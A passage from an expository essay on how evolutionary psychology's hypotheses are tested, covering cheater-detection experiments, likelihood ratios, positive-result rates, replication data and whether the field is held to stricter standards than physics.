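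The prediction that equality would shrink sex differences in general has failed, and social-role theorists should say so. But the idea that freedom reveals evolved differences is also weak, because evolutionary psychologists could have explained other results just as easily. If sex differences had been the same in every country, they could have said that evolved preferences are universal, and if the differences had been largest in unequal countries, they could have said that hardship makes a partner's money more important. To test the idea properly, they would have to specify in advance which differences equality should enlarge. Equal countries also tend to be rich, which makes it hard to separate the effects of equality and wealth.

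If women value a partner's earnings only because they lack their own, high-earning women should care less about a partner's earnings than other women in the same country. Some American studies in the early 1990s found that women who expected to earn well cared at least as much as other women. This counts against the simplest social explanation, but it is only modest evidence for an evolved preference, because people with high incomes often want partners from the same social class.

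### Detecting cheats

Leda Cosmides argued that cooperation could not have evolved unless people could spot cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She proposed that humans have a specialised mechanism for detecting them, and tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason had invented in the 1960s.

In a typical version of Wason's puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and the task is to choose the cards that could show whether the rule is false. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A but not 7. They do much better at choosing the right cards, the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, when the cards represent four people in a bar and the rule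 is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18.

People might do well on the bar problem because they already know the rule, so Cosmides invented unfamiliar rules, such as one that only men with a facial tattoo may eat cassava root. In her 1989 experiments, about three-quarters of people chose correctly when the story presented cassava as a privilege that men had to earn. Only about a fifth did so when a similar rule described where people lived and what they ate. Both rules were unfamiliar, so familiarity could not explain the difference.

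Cosmides also reversed the rule, to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". Logically, testing this rule requires checking the men with tattoos and the men who don't eat cassava. Most people still checked the men who ate cassava and the men without tattoos, either of whom might be cheating, so the social story had not simply helped people to reason logically.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a better rival explanation than familiarity, which was that people learn a general way of reasoning about permission rules, where someone must do one thing before they may do another. This also predicts that people will look for cheats, but it predicts that they will reason well about permission rules that involve no benefit too. People do reason well about safety rules, such as wearing gloves before cleaning up blood, although someone who breaks such a rule gains nothing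 from anyone else. Cosmides and John Tooby responded by proposing a second specialised mechanism for avoiding hazards.

The proposal that people have separate mechanisms for reasoning about cheating and about safety rules was testable, although it looked ad hoc, because brain damage might harm one mechanism and spare the other. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues reported on a patient, R.M., who answered 70 per cent of problems about safety rules correctly but only 39 per cent of problems about cheating. People without brain damage did about equally well on both. This result would be unexpected if a single mechanism handled all reasoning about permission, although one patient is a small basis for a general conclusion.

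Dan Sperber and colleagues objected in 1995 that people solve Wason's puzzle whenever the story draws attention to the case that would break the rule, and they produced high scores with stories that had nothing to do with cheating. Also, in the ordinary version people must find out whether a rule is true, while in the social version they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. Because these are different tasks, comparing them can't show that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheating.

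In a 2010 experiment, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby kept a social rule the same but changed what possible rule-breakers stood to gain. People were worse at finding violations that were accidental or brought no benefit. This supports the view that people are especially sensitive to cheating, and a general theory of attention would need some extra assumption to explain it.

Costello and colleagues list cheater detection among the field's strongly supported hypotheses. The evidence for the behavioural claim is good, though still disputed. But it doesn't establish that the mechanism evolved to detect cheats. Children everywhere have plenty of chances to learn about cheats, so finding the same skill among hunter-gatherers would not rule out learning. R.M.'s injury doesn't rule it out either, because brain damage can also destroy a person's ability to read while sparing speech, and reading is not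 an adaptation.

### Heights and familiar faces

Two of DeBruine's other examples in 2009 were tests in which existing theories predicted a different result from the evolutionary hypothesis. Russell Jackson and Lawrence Cormack reasoned that people are more likely to fall when climbing down than when climbing up, so they predicted that a drop would look larger from the top than from the bottom. One existing theory predicted the opposite, because climbing up takes more effort, and another predicted no difference.

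Jackson and Cormack took people to a car park 14.4 metres high and asked them to position a researcher as far away as the building was tall. People placed the researcher 20.6 metres away on average from the ground and 26.5 metres away from the roof. Almost 90 per cent overestimated more from the roof. The result contradicted both older theories, so it was much better evidence than a successful prediction that every theory shared.

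DeBruine tested how people respond to faces that resemble their own. Mating with a close relative is genetically risky, but helping one can spread shared genes. She therefore predicted that people would trust a face resembling their own more than other people would, but find it less attractive for a purely sexual relationship. She made an opposite-sex version of each participant's face, and participants responded to their own versions as she had predicted. The "halo effect", in which people credit attractive faces with other good qualities, would instead have made trust and attraction rise or fall together.

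In both cases the evolutionary hypothesis did better than the rival hypotheses in the experiment, but neither experiment tested the obvious alternative, that people learn these responses. People learn from experience that falls hurt, which might make a drop look larger from above. They also grow up with relatives who look like them, whom they trust and whom their culture forbids them to have sex with. Psychologists could test the claim about relatives' faces by studying people who grew up apart from their biological families. If people learn the response from family faces, adopted people should respond to faces that resemble their adoptive relatives rather than their biological ones.

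## Whether the two fields are held to different standards

Many evolutionary psychologists think critics demand more proof from them than from other psychologists. Physicists, meanwhile, can spend whole careers on string theory without a decisive test. Whether this is unfair depends on whether "standard" means the kind of evidence a field relies on, how much evidence it needs before accepting a claim, or how confident its researchers should be in the end.

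### Evidence, thresholds and confidence

It is fair to expect different kinds of evidence from physics and evolutionary psychology, because they study different subjects. For example, Fermilab's physicists had to map a magnetic field, while David Buss's collaborators had to survey people in 33 countries.

A difference in how much evidence each field needs is more serious. If scientists accepted a physical theory once it was 80 per cent likely to be true but insisted on 99 per cent for a psychological one, psychologists could reasonably object. But asking for more evidence isn't always a double standard. Lyons's different sigma thresholds for different discoveries are reasonable, because a claim that starts out less probable needs stronger evidence to reach the same final probability.

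Low confidence in a field's hypotheses doesn't show that they have been treated unfairly, because researchers reach their level of confidence by weighing the evidence. An examiner who marks every script by the same scheme will still give some students low marks.

### The best evidence a field can get

Some defenders of evolutionary psychology argue that critics should judge a field by the best evidence it can obtain. Nobody can rerun human evolution, but nobody can build a star either, and that does not make astronomy less scientific. Jerry Coyne made a similar point in his reply to Subrena Smith.

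This is a good argument about how to judge researchers, but a poor one about how to judge their hypotheses. A detective who follows every lead in a murder at a burnt-down house shouldn't be blamed for the missing fingerprints, but the jury shouldn't convict on weak evidence just because it was the best the detective could find.

Suppose a psychologist gives an evolutionary hypothesis a 20 per cent chance of being true, and the best obtainable evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. That evidence raises the probability to 43 per cent, however hard it was to collect. Similarly, string theorists can't be blamed for lacking a powerful enough collider, but its absence is no reason to be more confident in string theory.

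Critics can make the opposite mistake of counting missing evidence against a hypothesis. Minds don't fossilise, so there would be no fossil minds whether or not disgust evolved to prevent disease. Their absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the psychologist's estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

### One measure for both fields

A likelihood ratio of 20 represents the same strength of evidence whether the result came from a collider or a questionnaire, so the ratio is a natural way to compare evidence across the two fields.

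The measure works less well when researchers disagree about the rival explanations. To calculate the ratio, they need to know how probable the result E would be if the hypothesis H were false, which is

P(E|not H) = w₁ × P(E|R₁) + w₂ × P(E|R₂) + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rivals, and each w is the probability of that rival if H is false.

Suppose the finding that women care more than men about a partner's earnings had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the preference evolved, a 90 per cent chance if it comes from social roles, and a 5 per cent chance if neither is true. One psychologist thinks that, if the evolutionary hypothesis is false, social roles are 90 per cent likely to be the explanation, which makes P(E|not H) 0.815 and the likelihood ratio 1.1. Another puts that chance at 10 per cent, which gives 0.135 and a ratio of 6.7. They use the same data and the same rule, but the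 first regards the finding as almost worthless as evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis, and the second regards it as fairly good evidence.

Psychologists can avoid part of this problem by comparing two specific theories. The finding has a probability of 0.9 under both the evolutionary and the social explanation, so the ratio is 1 and both psychologists should agree that the finding doesn't help to choose between them. But this works only if each theory is definite enough to imply a probability for the result. Physicists had such theories for the 1919 eclipse but don't have them for the multiverse.

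Different prior probabilities cause a separate disagreement. If two people accept a likelihood ratio of 10 but start at 5 and 50 per cent, they end at 34 and 91 per cent. A second independent result with the same ratio raises these to 84 and 99 per cent. An evolutionary psychologist and a sceptic can therefore disagree about whether a hypothesis is established, even if they agree about every experiment and about how probable a hypothesis must be to be accepted.

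### How often researchers report success

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched more than 10,000 journals for papers that reported testing a hypothesis, and scored 2,434 of them by whether they reported at least partial support for it. In psychology and psychiatry 91.5 per cent did, compared with 70.2 per cent in space science. One would expect the opposite pattern, because psychologists' studies are usually less likely than physicists' to detect a real effect.

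Good hypotheses alone cannot easily explain a success rate of 91.5 per cent. Even if every hypothesis were true, an ordinary study would detect the effect only 64 per cent of the time, by Meehl's estimate. The difference must come from some mixture of better studies than Meehl assumed, unpublished failures, analyses chosen because they worked, and hypotheses that researchers adjusted after seeing the results.

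The comparison with physics is less clear. After adjusting for papers that tested several hypotheses, Fanelli found that the odds of a positive result, relative to space science, were 4.9 times as high in psychology and psychiatry, 4.0 times as high in materials science, 2.7 times as high in the general social sciences and 2.4 times as high in physics. Astronomers may be more likely to write that they "tested the hypothesis" when it failed. Fanelli knew which field each paper came from when scoring it, though an assistant agreed on 18 of 20 papers.

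In another comparison, closer to evolutionary psychology, the odds of a positive result were about twice as high in studies of human behaviour as in studies of other animals' behaviour. Fanelli suggests that people may sense what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

Registered Reports give a better idea of how much the publishing process contributes. In this format, a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to accept a paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The standard papers reported support for 96 per cent of these hypotheses, compared with 44 per cent in the Registered Reports.

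Some of that gap may exist because psychologists often use Registered Reports to repeat findings they already doubt. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each Registered Report with two standard papers and counted all their hypotheses instead of only the first. The gap was smaller but still large: on average, 46 per cent of the hypotheses in a Registered Report had at least partial support, compared with 78 per cent in a standard paper. O'Mahony also found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in Registered Reports, so the format seems to reduce selective reporting without making psychologists' predictions clearer.

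In Registered Reports, as in the blind analyses at Fermilab, researchers fix their methods before they see the results. The journal also commits to publishing the study even if the results don't support the hypothesis. Particle physicists need this commitment less, because a failed search still gives them something to publish, such as a new lower limit on the proton's lifetime.

### What replication shows about evolutionary psychology

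In the newest large replication project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49.3 per cent replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The rate for the 58 psychology papers was 49.0 per cent. Other ways of judging success gave overall rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent.

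Effects were also smaller in the replications than in the original studies, with the median correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.11 in the psychology papers and from 0.25 to 0.10 across all fields. This makes both failed and successful replications harder to interpret. The replications had an excellent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, but a study of 545 people, the median size, has only about a 65 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some failed replications may therefore have missed real but small effects. But a correlation of 0.10 is also about the size that Ferguson and Heene found between variables with no theoretical connection, so a successful replication at that size is weak support for a theory.

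Tyner and colleagues give no separate replication rate for evolutionary psychology in their main results, and the average for psychology is a poor substitute. In the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, about half the effects in cognitive psychology were significant again when retested, but only a quarter of those in social psychology were. Evolutionary psychologists study subjects from both areas, and how well their own findings replicate varies just as widely. Sex differences in mate preferences have replicated well, but the fertility shift in women's preferences for masculine faces has not.

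Records of individual replications don't establish how often findings in evolutionary psychology replicate. FORRT's *Evolution and Human Behavior*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists eight studies from that journal, at least four of them with a failed replication. Eight is a tiny share of the journal's output, which is about 70 articles a year according to Replication Index's *2024 Replicability Report for the Journal ‘Evolution and Human Behavior’* (2024). Researchers also choose which studies to repeat, often because they doubt them. Measuring the field's replication rate would require repeating a random sample of its studies.

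Even that rate would mostly concern claims about present behaviour, not claims about how it evolved.

### Whether critics single the field out

The survey that Costello and colleagues cite as evidence of a misconception also covered other fields. In *Quantifying Common Criticisms of Evolutionary Psychology*, Jonason and Schmitt (2016) asked 111 academics how much they agreed with 16 criticisms of evolutionary psychology, general psychology and evolutionary biology, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

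| Criticism | Evolutionary psychology | General psychology | Evolutionary biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories are not falsifiable | 2.89 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| Assumptions are not testable | 2.91 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Has questionable political implications | 2.77 | 2.40 | 2.25 |
| Relies too much on college students | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.05 |

The academics judged evolutionary psychology more harshly than either of the fields it draws on, except on samples, where they thought general psychology was worse. The gap on falsifiability was substantial, at about 0.6 standard deviations. But Jonason and Schmitt recruited partly through mailing lists for social psychologists and sex researchers, and of the 254 people who started the survey, 111 gave usable answers about all three fields. Fewer than half of those 111 had a doctorate.

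Jonason and Schmitt describe the resistance to evolutionary psychology as "motivated", but their data give this only modest support, and they call the links between liberal politics and criticism weak. For example, people who were more opposed to some groups dominating others made slightly more conceptual criticisms of the field, including the charge that it is unfalsifiable. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in these criticisms.

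Conway and Schaller (2002) offer another explanation, which doesn't involve bias. In *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories*, they argue that critics who call the field unfalsifiable mostly mean that its theories are hard to verify. If men and women turned out not to differ in the age of partner they prefer, this would count equally against evolutionary and social explanations of such a difference. But if they do differ, a psychologist has to accept more claims to believe the evolutionary explanation than to believe one about present-day social roles.

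Conway and Schaller describe this as a series of steps. Scientists ask how well the results match a hypothesis, and how easily something else could explain them. If the match scores 0.7 out of 1 and the other explanations score 0.1, support for the hypothesis is 0.7 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.63. Scientists then ask the same questions about the step from the hypothesis to a psychological theory, and about the step from that theory to an evolutionary history. With the same scores each time, support falls to 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.40, for the psychological theory, and to 0.25 for the evolutionary history.

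The scores are invented, and multiplying them treats the doubts at each step as independent. A result that would be very surprising without the evolutionary history can support every step at once. For this reason, Conway and Schaller advise evolutionary psychologists to look for predictions that no other theory makes. They also recommend weighing a supposed adaptation's drawbacks and benefits, and separating claims about the present from claims about the past.

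Their account explains why a fair-minded academic might rate evolutionary psychology lower than general psychology. It does less to explain why people also seem to resist evolutionary histories more than cultural ones. Eagly and Wood's social-role theory, a cultural account, also includes a historical claim about how men and women came to do different work. Conway and Schaller point out that evolutionary theories usually reach further back in time and rely more on their historical claims, which are fair reasons for extra doubt. They also suspect that evolution seems so complicated that people assume there must be another explanation, even if they can't think of one. It is reasonable to worry that a better explanation hasn't been found yet, but that worry should apply to cultural histories too.

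Jonason and Schmitt's survey can't distinguish a double standard from a fair response to a more ambitious claim. An experiment could do so by showing academics the same data with either an evolutionary explanation or a cultural one that reaches equally far into the past, and asking how convincing they find the explanation. If they rated the evolutionary explanation less convincing even though both explained the data equally well, the complaint of a double standard would have much better support.

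### Social consequences and the burden of proof

Some philosophers defend a higher standard of evidence for claims about human nature because mistakes could hurt people. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how sure scientists need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, so they should demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philip Kitcher applied similar reasoning to human sociobiology, a forerunner of evolutionary psychology, in his 1985 book *Vaulting Ambition*. People could use a false claim that some inequality is natural to justify leaving it alone.

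A short calculation shows how the argument works. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, F the harm done by accepting it if it is false, and M the harm done by rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less harm on average if

(1 − p) × F < p × M, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the hypothesis should be accepted when its probability exceeds 50 per cent. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 per cent. For a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 20 per cent, this change raises the likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold from 4 to 36.

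This justifies requiring stronger evidence before acting on a hypothesis, but it does not make the hypothesis less likely to be true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave other people to decide what to do. In practice, reporting and deciding are hard to separate, because scientists also have to decide which data to trust and when to publish. Still, a critic who thinks a hypothesis is 60 per cent likely should say so, even while arguing that no government should rely on it.

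The argument also applies to particular claims instead of whole fields. The hypothesis that men evolved to rape when they lack partners could influence courts and prevention programmes, so it needs strong evidence. The hypothesis that a vertical drop looks larger from the top than from the bottom has no comparable consequences. Rejecting a true hypothesis can also be harmful. A prevention programme based on a false social explanation of rape may fail to protect anyone, so social explanations that guide policy should meet the same standard of evidence.

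### Whether physicists get off lightly

Critics of string theory, such as Peter Woit and Sabine Hossenfelder, think physicists judge famous theories too leniently. An evolutionary psychologist might add that journalists rarely dismiss string theory as a just-so story, although nobody has confirmed a prediction unique to it.

Physicists work on string theory without treating it as established, so the standard for accepting it is at least as high as for any hypothesis about jealousy. String theory and hypotheses about jealousy also carry different risks. If string theory is false, physicists will have wasted money and careers, but nobody is likely to have lost their rights because of it.

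The complaint that the two fields are held to different standards is more convincing when it is about how much confidence their claims deserve. If a long chain of inference is a reason to doubt an evolutionary history, it is also a reason to doubt a multiverse that depends on both eternal inflation and the string landscape. Conway and Schaller's arithmetic would reduce support for that multiverse in the same way.

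Physicists have one good reason to give their colleagues more credit. Conway and Schaller note that scientists find a new theory easier to believe if the same general approach has produced true theories before, and Richard Dawid makes a similar argument for string theory from the success of earlier particle physics. Evolutionary psychologists can likewise cite the success of evolutionary theory in explaining other animals. In both cases, researchers could test most of the successful theories more directly than the theory those successes are used to support.
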